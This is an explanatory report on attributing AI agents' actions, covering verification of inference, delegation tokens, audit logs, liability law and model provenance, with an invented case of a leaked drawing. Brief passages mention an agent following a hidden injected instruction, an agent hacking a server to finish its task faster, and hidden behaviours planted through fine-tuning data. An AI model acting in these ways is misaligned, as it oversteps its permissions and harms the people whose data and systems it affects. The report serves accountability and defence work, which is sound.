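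Storage is a larger burden than you might expect from the 1%. Guo and colleagues estimate about 1 KB of recorded data per token for the largest open models. At that rate, a service that sends a million 500-token replies a day would record about 500 GB a day, or roughly 180 TB a year. Fingerprints of TOPLOC's size would take about 4 GB a day, and a 32-byte commitment for each reply would take only 32 MB a day.

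The paper's scheme lets the provider delete the scores after a deadline if nobody has asked for an audit. In the email case, the drawing turned up a month later. If the provider had kept the scores for only two weeks, the firm would hold a commitment that nobody could open.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model with a published commitment produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the weights. The provider's software turns the calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. Nobody has to trust the provider or a chip maker, but producing the proof takes far more computation than generating the reply.

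The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, after 986 seconds of preparation. Each new token takes one pass, so a reply of 2,000 tokens would have needed about 18 days of proving, by an estimate that Karvonen and colleagues cite. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters at 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper's own method opens a small sample of the committed activations, which takes milliseconds, but it relies on another model's activations being measurably different.

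Proof times have fallen quickly. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved a run of the small model GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it runs on a faster chip, but it doesn't yet hide the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts published systems at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, so a 500-token reply would take between 10 seconds and seven and a half minutes. That is still 10 to 1,000 times slower than running the model without a proof. Proving agent runs is also becoming feasible. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a whole run of a coding assistant in about 100 seconds.

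Sampling reduces the computation further. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to the whole calculation, split into 47 chunks for a small model, and proves only the two end chunks and a random selection of the rest. With five random chunks, this took 277 seconds instead of 1,256. But if a provider had altered just one of the 45 middle chunks, five samples would find it only one time in nine.

Song's FlashProve-Next, from November 2026, also uses sampling and addresses another weakness of earlier systems. Most of them prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while providers run versions that use rounded decimals. The two can give different results, so an honest provider may be unable to produce a proof. FlashProve-Next leaves the serving software unmodified, records what it computed, and checks randomly chosen steps, with an allowance for rounding at each one. The provider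 also commits in advance to its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing tokens, so the customer can detect changes to either without seeing them.

By default, a proof may pass when slightly less than half of the computation in a category is wrong. The system checks 105 samples in each of three categories. If half of the steps in one category were wrong, the chance that every sample there missed them would be 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would still succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹. Lowering the tolerance to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the proving work. Song argues that the usual ways to save money, such as sending a request to a smaller model, make nearly every step wrong and therefore exceed even the default limit.

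In calibration tests on five models, all 1.85 million honestly computed blocks fell within the rounding allowance. Proving one response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, using 153 samples. Song has not yet proved that this faster version hides everything it should. The method is better suited to settling a customer's later dispute than to checking every reply.

### Hardware attestation

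Some processors and GPUs can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. When the software starts, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. A customer can then check the signature and compare the hash with the hash of software it has reason to trust.

This works for closed weights. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server software is open source, so the customer can read it. The software hashes the secret weight file and includes the hash in the signed evidence. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) signs the model's hash together with the input, the system prompt, the output and a random value from the customer. This signature ties the reply to one set of weights, which an ordinary signed response can't do.

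A matching hash does not prove which model it belongs to. A provider could publish the hash of a mediocre model under an impressive name from the start, and every later check would succeed. The commitments used in zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness. *Attestable Audit* addresses this by running a benchmark inside another protected machine and certifying the score for weights with that hash. A customer can then hold the provider to a benchmark score as well as a model name.

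Zhou and colleagues report a slowdown below 7% for most queries on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, while Guo and colleagues cite about 20%. Either figure is far below the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and researchers have repeatedly broken protected areas by measuring side effects such as timing. Song adds that the approach depends on particular GPUs and doesn't work on Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium.

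### What works for closed weights, and what customers can buy

| Method | What it supports | Who must cooperate | Usable with closed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed response | Origin | Provider | Yes |
| Statistical test | Identity, over many replies | Nobody | Only to check a reseller against the official service, or to spot changes over time |
| Replay with a shared seed | Identity and computation | Provider; nobody at temperature 0 | No, unless an auditor gets the weights |
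| Activation fingerprint | Identity and most of the computation | Provider | No, unless an auditor gets the weights |
| Recorded scores with random audits | Identity and computation, over many replies | Provider | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Identity and computation, for one reply | Provider | Yes |
| Hardware attestation | Identity and computation; origin if it also signs the reply | Provider and chip maker | Yes |

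Every method that gives strong evidence about a closed model requires the provider's consent. Zhou and colleagues likewise surveyed cryptographic and hardware protections against providers and found that customers couldn't adopt any of them on their own. A provider might refuse because the methods take money and engineering time, or because it has something to hide, and its customers can't tell which.

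Existing products include Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which combines hardware attestation with published software images, and protected GPUs that the company Phala rents to customers to run their own AI applications. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced a zero-knowledge service with $20 million in funding. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable's technical post lists a limit of 16,000 tokens and a restriction to whole-number arithmetic, describes both as temporary, and labels the benchmarks as alpha results.

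Customers of an ordinary closed-model service have much less. Xing and colleagues conclude that existing platforms offer no reliable way to verify what a model generated, in what context and when. The engineering firm's best evidence is probably the provider's own stored copy of the conversation. *Hearsay* retrieved copies of this kind to check its ledger. If the copy contains the request to send the drawing, the provider can hardly deny it. If it doesn't, the firm can say that the provider altered the copy, and neither side can prove its case.

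### A valid proof can accompany a false answer

Suppose the firm asks the model who approved the drawing, and the model makes up a name. The provider could sign the reply, attest its hardware and produce a valid zero-knowledge proof, and the name would still be false. This evidence concerns how the provider got from the input to the output, and a model that sometimes generates false statements can do so even when the provider runs it correctly.

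The same is true of anything false in the input. Song explicitly excludes the truth of results from outside tools, so if a search tool returns a forged approval letter, the proof shows only that the calculation on that letter was correct.

Such a proof can still help the person who received the false answer, because the provider can no longer blame a cheaper substitute or an edited transcript. In the email case, it would show that the named model generated the request to send the drawing.

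## Whose action was it?

Even if the provider in the email case proves that its model generated the request to send the drawing, the mail server's log may show the employee as the sender, because the agent was using her account and the server recorded the account that the request came from. An investigator therefore has to distinguish the person's actions from the agent's in the records, and then establish what the person had allowed the agent to do. Legal responsibility for the result is decided under separate rules, often without settling either point.

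### Why an ordinary log names the wrong actor

A server can't directly detect who or what sent a request, so it checks a credential, such as a password, and logs the name attached to it. After login, the credential is usually a session cookie, a code that the browser sends with each later request. When an agent works in an employee's browser, the browser sends her cookie with the agent's requests, so the server logs them under her name.

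When people share an account, its name in a log doesn't show which of them was responsible for an action. If forty employees use an agent that logs in as `automation-bot`, the mail server records that name for all of them. API keys, the secret strings that many programs send with their requests, have a similar weakness, because a service accepts a key from anyone who has a copy. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against long-lived keys for agents partly because such keys "do not convey identity".

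With logs like these, an employee could leak the drawing on purpose and blame her agent, and she couldn't prove her innocence if the agent had leaked it.

### Impersonation and delegation

Most online services use the OAuth framework to let a program access a user's account without her password. The user logs in to an authorization server and approves the access. The server then gives the program an access token, a short-lived credential that represents the access she approved and that the program presents with each request.

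RFC 8693, an internet standard published in 2020, defines how a program can exchange one token for another, and it distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an agent impersonates a user, the new token names only the user, so the service that receives it can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the token names both, so the service can record that the agent acted for the user.

Suppose the employee's correspondence agent had handed the sending of the email to a separate mail agent. A delegation token for that step could look like this, with invented values:

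```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://mail.firm.example",
  "exp": 1793716200,
  "sub": "mokafor",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "correspondence-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, and its expiry time, 14:30 on 3 November 2026. The outer `sub` (subject) names the employee. The first `act` (actor) names the agent acting now, and the `act` nested inside it names the agent that acted before it. Without the `act` fields, the same token would be an impersonation token.

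The token helps an investigator only if the mail server copies all the names into its log. A server that records only the outer `sub` will still list the email under the employee's name alone. Under RFC 8693, a service also must not consider earlier agents in the chain when deciding whether to allow a request. The mail server would therefore judge the request by the rights of the employee and the mail agent, even if the firm had barred the correspondence agent from sending email.

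### The IETF's draft on agent identity

The AI Agent Authentication and Authorization draft, by Kasselman and colleagues, describes how to combine OAuth and other existing standards for agents, and calls the combination an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Engineers from Amazon's cloud business, the security firm Zscaler and OpenAI helped write it. The draft began as an individual proposal. By September 2026, WIMSE, the IETF's working group on the identity of running programs, had adopted it and replaced it with its own version. The group has agreed to develop the text, which can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard.

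Under AIMS, each agent has its own identifier, tied to a cryptographic key, and proves its identity with that key instead of a copied password. When an agent acts for someone, the access token names the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`. The July 2026 version (IETF, 2026) also sets a minimum for audit records. The table applies that minimum to the email case, again with invented values.

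| Minimum field | Entry in the email case |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `correspondence-agent` |
| User or system it acts for, if any | `mokafor` |
| Resource or tool | Mail server |
| Action requested and authorization decision | Send email; allowed |
| Time and an identifier linking related records | 14:22:07, run 5531 |
| Security or risk assessment that influenced the decision | No alerts for this agent |
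| Later withdrawal of access, and its cause | Access withdrawn on 4 December after the leak |

These fields would correct the mail server's log by showing that the agent had sent the email for the employee. They wouldn't settle the rest of the dispute, because the minimum doesn't include the model version, the employee's instruction or the arguments of the tool call. A log could therefore meet the minimum without recording the recipient's address. The draft requires tamper-evident records, but the firm's own policy determines how long to keep them.

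Many agents pause before a risky step and ask the user to click "yes". Under the AIMS draft, that click does not by itself authorize the step, and the agent must still get a grant from the authorization server. The server can, for example, send a request to an app on the employee's phone, where she can approve it without the agent handling her credentials.

This is a sensible rule, because the harness controls the agent's chat window. It could show the client's address but send the drawing elsewhere, or log a click that never happened. The same principle applies to the earlier example of an email to a press address, where a "yes" in the chat window didn't count as approval. But the phone message has to be specific. If she is asked only whether the agent may send email, her approval proves little about this email. The draft also acknowledges that its suggested protocol for phone approvals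 doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises during a run.

The largest gap is in the step from an instruction to a permission. The draft calls the user's task a mission, usually written in ordinary language. It relies on a planning step to determine which permissions the mission needs, but how to do this is outside its scope. The employee in the email case disputes how her request became a permission. She asked the agent to tidy up the correspondence, and some software or person decided that this required permission to send email. The grant can prove that the agent had the permission, but not that her request implied it.

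### Separate records from the user, the agent and the service

A delegation token shows the chain of agents at one moment. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each participant also keep its own record of the whole interaction. The user's side records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and hand-offs, and the outside service records each request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. The requests carry a shared identifier so that an auditor can join the records afterwards.

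In their example, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. It contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Without linked records, she can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund. An opinion piece in the Observer describes the same problem with a chain of medical agents that leads to a patient receiving the wrong drug. At best, each company has a log that suggests its own system wasn't at fault, and no log shows what one system passed to the next.

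The design also records every change in an agent's permissions, so an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. In one of the draft's sample records, an agent creates a calendar event for a user at 10:00, apparently with permission to write to the calendar. In another from the same run, the user approves that permission at 10:02. The samples only illustrate the format and the timing is probably accidental, but in a real log those two entries would suggest that the agent had acted two minutes before it had permission, which a log of actions alone wouldn't show.

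The drafts still need consistent field definitions. AIMS puts the user in `sub`, while the sample token in the auditing draft puts the agent there and lists the user elsewhere. Software written for AIMS would record the agent in that token as the user. The auditing draft describes its field names as placeholders, so there is time to fix this.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. Businesses also have a reason not to take part, because a record that traces a hand-off also assigns blame, as the Observer piece points out. The piece therefore predicts that demand for such records will come from the companies that carry the liability, much as insurers and buyers pushed aviation into keeping maintenance records.

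### Permits tied to the exact request

Access tokens expire within minutes or hours, and a grant to "send email" covers many possible emails. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a lasting record of each decision, called a permit. Before sending a request, the software puts the contents into a standard form, so that identical requests always have identical bytes, and hashes them. It then signs a permit containing the hash and the decision to allow, refuse or ask for more approval. After sending the request, it creates a second record containing the hash of what it sent.

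If somebody approved an email to the client and the agent sent one to an outside address, the hash of the approved action would differ from the hash of the action taken. A permit tied to a specific action in this way is much more precise than a general permission, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check it later.

The hash covers the body of the request but not its web address or headers. An email service that takes the recipient's address in the body would be covered, but a service that puts the important detail in the web address would not be, unless the firm added another signature. Munoz's existing software also does not fill in the field for the person the agent acts for. Its permits therefore show that somebody's policy allowed this exact email, but not on whose behalf the agent was acting.

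Munoz works for Keel API, a company that sells this kind of software, and no one is required to adopt his format. The IETF lets anyone submit an individual draft, which expires after six months unless the author renews it.

| Document | What it adds | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Tokens that name the user and a chain of agents | Published standard since 2020 |
| AIMS | Agent identity, minimum audit fields, rule on confirmations | Adopted by the WIMSE group; still a draft |
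| Auditing architecture | Linked records from user, agent and service | Individual draft, second version, September 2026 |
| Signed permits | A signature over the exact request and the decision | Individual draft, second version, July 2026 |

### Public identifiers and payment mandates

An outsider who receives a message from a firm's agent can't use an identifier that only the firm understands. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual IETF draft by an Anthropic engineer, extends AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement of which agent is calling, and an outside service checks the signature against the platform's published keys. The platform must never give an old agent's identifier to a new agent, because log entries about the old agent would then appear to describe the new one.

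ERC-8004, a proposal from 2025, puts a public register of agents on the Ethereum blockchain instead. An agent's owner can sell or transfer its entry, so an investigator has to check who owned the agent when it acted. Both kinds of identifier point to an agent and perhaps to its operator, but not to whoever gave the agent its instructions.

Payments need stronger evidence, because a shop and a bank have to know that a buyer agreed to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in 2025, uses mandates, which are statements that the buyer signs with her key. She signs the exact basket and price if she is present, or conditions in advance, such as "running shoes, size 39, under $100", if she isn't. A separate mandate shows the bank that an agent was involved. The agent can't forge her signature, but if she signed only conditions, she may still say that she never wanted the shoes it chose.

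US banking law doesn't fit this complaint well. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, a payment counts as unauthorized if someone without actual authority started it and the customer received no benefit from it. According to Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, customers who dispute an agent's purchase may struggle to show that they received no benefit. If an agent orders 260 portions of food and they arrive, the bank can argue that the customer benefited. The rule also generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave her means of access to the person who made it, and a bank could try to apply this to an agent that she had connected to her account.

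### Which agent in the chain made the mistake

Signed tokens can show which agents took part in a failed run without showing which of them caused the failure. Researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent at fault. Who and When, a benchmark published in 2025, contains failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each run, people marked the agent at fault and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

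The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Language models named the agent more accurately when they read the whole transcript at once, but found the step more accurately when they read it one entry at a time. The automated methods that Nian and colleagues tested in 2026 did hardly any better, even when the transcripts included the agents' names.

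Abduct, Act, Predict, another 2025 method, made more progress on finding the step at fault. It prompts a language model to infer the cause of the failure, imagine a correction at a particular step, and predict whether the run would have succeeded with it. On systems that software had put together, it found the right step in 47.5% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the earlier method. On systems that people had designed, it found the right step in 29.3% of cases, compared with 12.1%. The results on human-designed systems are the better guide to an office system, and there the method still picked the wrong step about seven times in ten.

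These tools could save an engineer time by suggesting where to look first, but they can't support a claim against a supplier. If the complete input was recorded, re-running the suspect step in a sandbox gives much better evidence.

Even a perfect tool would not settle who was to blame. Suppose the correspondence agent took the outside address from a hidden instruction, and the mail agent sent the drawing without checking the address. Correcting either step would have prevented the leak, but under the benchmark's definition only the correspondence agent is at fault, because it acted first. A court could also ask why the mail agent had no check, and why the firm let either agent send drawings without approval.

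### What the law makes of "my agent did it"

In law, an agent is normally a person or company that acts for a principal. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was acting for her own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by a US law firm, concludes that this works against companies, because they can't claim that a tool was on a frolic.

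The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 is a US model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under UETA, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human was aware of it. So if the engineering firm's agent clicks "I agree" on a supplier's website, the firm is probably bound.

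UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. This can be proved in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A delegation token or a signed permit could be part of that proof. An ordinary login record could be too, which is a reason to be careful with logs that name the wrong actor.

UETA also lets an individual undo a transaction if she made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that a contract can't remove this right, and argues that customers could use it to reverse the mistakes of AI agents that shop for them, whatever the provider's terms. A court might disagree, because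 the Act covers the individual's own error in dealing with the other side's program, and here the mistake would be her own agent's. Providers can avoid the question by letting customers review and correct an order before it goes through.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It takes effect only in countries that enact it. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system to carry it out. Under an optional provision, the other party can't rely on an action if the person who used the system couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

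Under that provision, a user's claim that she never wanted the action would carry some weight. But the provision concerns dealings between the parties to a contract, so it wouldn't help the engineering firm recover a drawing from someone outside the contract.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that trades made by two trading programs were binding, even though a fault on a cryptocurrency platform had led to prices about 250 times the market price. The platform had reversed the trades. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the judges considered what the programmer on the winning side had known when he wrote the program.

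### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger booking flights after his grandmother's death that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after booking. The airline refused to pay. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that it "should be obvious" to the airline that it was responsible for everything on its website (quoted in Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024, *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts*). It awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

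The facts in this case were easy to establish because the passenger had a screenshot of the conversation and an Air Canada employee had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. The airline argued only that the words weren't its own. Better logs wouldn't have changed the outcome here, but a passenger without a screenshot might have needed the airline's log to prove his claim.

The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but other cases support the same conclusion. *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026), by the Australian firm Astris Law, groups the decision with *Quoine* and an Australian case against Trivago, a hotel comparison website whose ranking system misled customers. It concludes that the business that deployed an agent will most likely be liable for the agent's mistakes. *Quoine* is weaker support for this than the other two cases, because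 the platform lost for reversing trades that its own contract made final.

Companies that supply the deployer can also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court let a job applicant pursue the theory that a supplier of hiring software was the employer's agent. "Agent" here means the company, not its software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court allowed claims that treat a chatbot app as a defective product. It also allowed claims against Google because the plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed technology and support. According to the Observer piece, the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so the ruling set no precedent.

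### Contracts that move the blame to the customer

Providers' contracts generally put the risk on the customer. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that every major supplier of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of outputs and typically limits damages to the previous 12 months' fees. These clauses now also cover agents' actions.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individuals but not business customers, make the user responsible for all "Actions" that Claude takes on her behalf. The terms warn that these Actions may not "operate as you intended". As far as the law allows, the terms also limit Anthropic's liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous six months. Under that limit, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $120.

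Meta's commercial terms from 30 October 2026 make customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* adds that businesses using Meta's customer-service agents must also reimburse Meta for claims that arise from them. In its example, an agent on WhatsApp misstates a refund policy, and the business may owe money to its own customer, as Air Canada did, and have to pay Meta's legal costs. The article advises businesses to assume that the clause is enforceable, although enforceability depends on the claim and the applicable law.

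OpenAI revised its terms for a new business service on 18 November, after lawyers criticised a broad waiver of claims. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, the new version limits the waiver to claims arising from the customer's own "Business Agent".

Such clauses bind only the people who accepted them. The engineering firm's client never agreed to the provider's terms, so it can sue the firm, and perhaps the provider too. The clauses determine who ultimately bears the cost. A supplier's promise to reimburse the firm doesn't prevent the client's lawsuit either, and according to the Observer piece, the supplier will almost certainly have capped the amount.

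The customer also takes on the risk with less information than the provider, which builds the model and often holds the best record of the model's replies. A firm that accepts responsibility for an agent's actions should therefore insist that the same contract give it access to those records. Access may be easier to obtain than a higher limit on damages, since it costs the provider little unless there is a dispute.

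### The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act

Contract law can bind a company to an action that nobody intended, but criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind. For example, the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Dickinson Wright describes a gap between "nobody meant to" and "real damage was done". This gap can arise when an agent breaks into a server because that was the quickest way to finish its task, since the company running it may not have known.

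Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. The bill would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop them.

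The word "recklessly" may cause trouble because this description applies it to the agent, and recklessness normally means that a person knew of a risk and ignored it. Hawley himself proposed liability for companies that design agents recklessly and for users who deploy them recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, which summarised his remarks and article a day earlier. That version would be easier for a court to apply because it puts the fault with people.

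The bill is not law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. The bill also covers only hacking. In the email case, the agent was allowed to read the file and sent it from an account the firm had given it, so the client would still have to rely on contract or negligence.

If the bill passed, logs would become evidence of what companies knew. An operator whose logs showed its agent probing a server in March would find it hard to deny in June that it knew of the risk. Some companies might respond by recording less, so such a liability law works best alongside a duty to keep records.

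### Where technical attribution ends

The amount of technical evidence needed in a dispute depends on who is arguing. The client whose drawing leaked has to show little more than that it came from the firm's mail system, because the firm is likely to be responsible whether the employee or the agent sent it. If the firm dismisses the employee for leaking the drawing, she needs much more evidence, and her best defence is a token that names the agent as the actor and a record of the prompt she typed.

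A dispute between the firm and its provider depends first on the contract and then on whether the model generated the request. A prosecutor would also have to prove what a person knew or intended, which tokens do not record.

If the records all show that the employee asked the agent to tidy up the correspondence, the authorization server had given the agent permission to send email, the mail agent sent the drawing at 14:22, and the outside server accepted it, nobody can deny those events. People can still dispute whether her request reasonably covered the email, whether the firm was careless to grant the permission, and whether the provider should have made its model harder to mislead. More logging can give a judge better facts, but these are questions about what people should have done, and the answers depend on legal duties and contract terms that no signature can verify.

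## Can an output be traced to a model version and its training data?

In the email case, the contractor who supplied training examples for the firm's customised model says that his data were clean. Suppose that the provider hosts this model for the firm. To check the contractor's claim, an investigator has to trace the request to send the drawing back to the model version that generated it, that version's weights file, the fine-tuning run (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) that produced the file, the base model that the run started from, and the datasets used in the run. Each of these links needs its own record, and somebody may have a reason to deny it.

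| Link | Record that would prove it | Who could deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Product name to dated version | Log of the version behind the name at that minute | The provider |
| Dated version to weights file | Signed list of file hashes for each version | The provider |
| Weights file to fine-tuning run | Training log that ends with the file's hash | The team that ran the training |
| Fine-tuning run to base model | Hash of the starting weights | A company that presents the model as its own work |
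| Fine-tuning run to datasets | Hash of each dataset, with its supplier and approver | The supplier, or the team that ran the training |

### Product names and dated versions

The provider can change which model a product name refers to. On 3 November, `draftsman-large` meant the version of 14 September. If the provider moves the name to a newer version on 1 December, an investigator who sends test prompts to `draftsman-large` on 4 December is testing a model that was not involved in the email. A log that records only the product name therefore can't link the email to a model version, which is the first step in tracing it to training data. Only the provider knows which version answered, and the provider is a party to the dispute.

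Release dates may not identify the version either, because providers often give a new version to a few users first. Two employees who request the same model name at the same minute can get different versions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to find out which version, prompts and settings were in use for that customer. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across configuration files, training records and email threads.

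A dated version name is much better evidence, but it is still a label the provider chose. A hash of the weights is needed to show that the label has always referred to the same ones.

### What a hash or signature on a model file shows

Large models usually come as several files, so the publisher's signing software hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. A customer who checks the files against the signed list before loading the model would detect a secret swap like the one planned for Husky AI, and the publisher can't plausibly deny having released those files. A customer of a hosted model never receives the files, so they also need proof that the provider served the model it signed.

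A hash identifies a file but gives no information about how the model will behave. For example, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares the open model Mistral-7B with a compressed copy. On a scale where identical weights score 1, the copy scored 0.998 and an unrelated model scored 0.003, yet the original and its copy would have different hashes.

The opposite mistake, trusting a model because its hash matches, is more dangerous. If the contractor's examples had introduced a hidden behaviour before the firm approved the model, the live model's hash would still match the approved one. The same file can also behave differently with another system prompt or temperature.

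### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a known flaw. An AI bill of materials adds the base model, the datasets, their licences and the training settings. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets.

Such a list is self-reported, so a company that wants to hide its base model can leave it out, even if it signs the list. Voluntary disclosure has a poor record. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, the field for a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models there.

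### The lifecycle audit trail

A bill of materials describes a model at one moment. Ojewale and colleagues propose a running log that covers the model's whole life, from the choice of data to incidents after release, and includes the decisions people made. Software logs technical events, such as the start of a fine-tuning run, a test result or a change of settings. People write three kinds of entry. An approval authorises a step, a risk waiver permits an exception to a normal control, and an attestation is a statement about something like a dataset's licence. Each of these entries gives the person responsible, the reason, the scope and any conditions.

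The table applies the design to the email case, with invented values.

| Date | Event | Written by | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | `DatasetRegistered` | Firm | Contractor's 4,000 examples, version 2, with hash |
| 19 August | `Attestation` | Contractor | Examples come only from letters the firm gave him |
| 20 August | `Approval` | Head of IT | Permits fine-tuning on this dataset |
| 9 September | `FineTuneStart` | Provider | Base model, dataset version, settings |
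| 10 September | `Evaluation` | Provider | Scores on a set of test letters |
| 12 September | `RiskWaiver` | Head of IT | Postpones the security test until October |
| 14 September | `DeploymentCompleted` | Provider | `draftsman-large-2026-09-14` goes live |

This trail would hold the contractor to his statement of 19 August. It would also show that the firm released the model without its usual security test, which an ordinary training log would leave out.

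The firm and the provider may not want to share their full logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each organisation publish signed pointers to its log entries. Each pointer contains the entry's location and number and a few harmless fields, such as a version name and a file hash. The firm could then cite the provider's entry for the fine-tuning run without seeing the provider's other records.

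All entries share a set of fields, including the time, the actor, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and they form a hash chain. The paper claims that replaying this chain shows that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this also requires an outside checkpoint, which the design leaves optional.

The researchers built a small working version in Python but did not test it in a live organisation. They also point out that the trail records the order of events, not their causes. Even if every entry is true, the trail shows only that the contractor's examples went into the model. To find out whether those examples caused the email, the firm could repeat the fine-tuning without them and run the same task many times on both versions in a sandbox.

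### Testing whether one model derives from another

If the records don't name the base model or are disputed, an investigator can look for traces of it in the finished model. Fine-tuning changes weights only a little, so a derived model's weights usually stay much closer to its parent's than to any other model's.

The modelDNA tool compares samples of the weights taken from the same positions in each model. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a model whose full download is about 15 GB. In a test on real models, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With only 107 unrelated pairs tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), which also compares weights, identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models.

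Comparing weights can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs. The new model may copy the original's behaviour closely without sharing any of its weights.

If the suspect model is available only as a service, an investigator can examine only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same random prompts and checks whether they choose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs.

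*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether two models are related by comparing their mistakes. It picks 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. In one example, a related model matched 39 of the 40 answers and an unrelated one matched 10. Over 770 model pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of related models with a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the method from Nikolić and colleagues detected 19.4%. Much of that gap came from differences in prompt format. When all models received plain prompts, Stemma detected 89.8% and the best older method 81.6%.

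A 1% false-alarm rate is still high for making accusations. If a developer screened 1,000 models, 20 of which derived from its own, Stemma would flag about 18 of those 20 and about ten unrelated models, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. The researchers warn against using a score as the sole basis for any claim. Neither they nor Nikolić and colleagues tested detection of copied models that a developer had deliberately disguised.

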